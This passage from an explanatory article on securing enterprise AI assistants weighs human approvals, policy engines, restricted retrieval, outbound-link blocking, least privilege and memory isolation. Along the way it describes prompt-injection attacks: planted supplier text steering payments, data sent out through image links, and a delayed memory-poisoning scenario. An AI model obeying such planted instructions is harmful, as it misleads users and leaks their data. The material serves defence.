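When a policy doesn't determine whether to allow a request, the software can ask the user to approve it. If 5% of 12,000 requests a year need approval and each approval takes two minutes, the 600 approvals take 20 hours, which most companies could spare. Keeping the user attentive is harder, because if only one of the 600 requests is hostile, the user may have clicked "approve" several hundred times before it appears.

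The CaMeL paper lists this fatigue among the system's limitations, along with the work of writing and maintaining policies. Willison shares both concerns. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, once fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Willison also finds security policies hard to reason about, even after two decades in the field.

Human approval is more useful for a few consequential actions than for every use of an untrusted file. The approval request should show facts recorded by the software, such as "this account number comes from the supplier's workbook and differs from the one in procurement's records", because planted text may influence any explanation the assistant writes.

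### Policy engines in products

A *policy engine* is software that compares each proposed action with a set of rules. Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform includes one that uses Contextual Agent Security, a design by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, the engine checks an agent's tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules before the calls run.

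Plain-language rules are easier for a company to write than CaMeL's Python functions. A finance manager could write "never pay an account that is not in procurement's records" without a programmer. But software can't apply such a sentence as exactly as it compares two labels. It probably needs a language model to interpret the sentence, so the engine may make mistakes that it would not make with a fixed rule. The university's notice shows that Google has adopted the approach, but it gives no test results.

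The engine checks tool calls, so it could stop a payment to the account in the workbook. The false summary would probably pass, because the analyst asked for a summary and the assistant supplied one.

### Simpler limits

A company can reduce its exposure without tracking every value, for example by restricting who can add files to the folders that assistants search. If 400 employees can save files there, any of them can put text, including a supplier's, in front of a colleague's assistant. If only a few people could add files, a supplier's new prices would take longer to appear in answers, and those people could still miss a planted instruction.

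Another way is to limit retrieval to approved sources for certain questions. For a question about approval status, the assistant would search only procurement's records. The supplier's note would never enter the context, so for that question this rule gives more protection than CaMeL or FIDES. The software has to choose the source before the model reads any outside file, or planted text could influence the choice. The analyst's budget request needs both prices and approval status, so it would require two separate searches.

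Blocking outbound links limits data theft. Microsoft's defences for Copilot include fixed rules against known methods of data theft (Microsoft, 2025). Such rules could stop an assistant's answer from loading an image from an outside address, which is how GeminiJack sent out its results. If the rules allow links to a list of permitted sites, attackers may be able to use a site on that list, as Zenity's researchers did.

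*Least privilege* means giving an assistant only the access its task requires. To prepare a budget, the finance assistant may need to read prices but not to send email. Costa and colleagues tested a version of this by having a model remove unnecessary tools at the start of each task. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20 without any label tracking. The remaining 20 presumably relied on tools that the tasks did require. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends combining labels with least privilege.

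### Isolating memory

Saved memories need similar limits because they can outlast the document that caused them. Microsoft (2026) described a hypothetical attack in which a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions about the user's schedule. The assistant does nothing at first. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions, the assistant saves a memory containing the attacker's text, and the attacker begins receiving updates to the schedule.

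Microsoft advises establishing where a memory came from, and whether the user wanted it, before saving it. Software outside the model should then control who can use it, because "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". Microsoft's more detailed guidance recommends using access controls to separate memories by user, agent and organisation, and recording each memory's source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. The assistant should treat a retrieved memory as possibly wrong and check it again for hostile content before using it.

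Microsoft says Copilot already removes suspected injections before saving a memory. It also designed Copilot to check whether each explicit request to save a memory matches what the user wanted. These checks rely partly on classifiers, and Microsoft gives no figures for how often they fail. The access controls are more predictable but make systems more complex, and the detailed logs have to be weighed against employees' privacy.

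Isolation would prevent a false memory in the finance analyst's assistant from reaching the legal department's assistant directly, but the claim could still get there through a shared budget. If the budget had lost its label, the legal department's assistant could save the claim as a new memory and record a finance document as its source.
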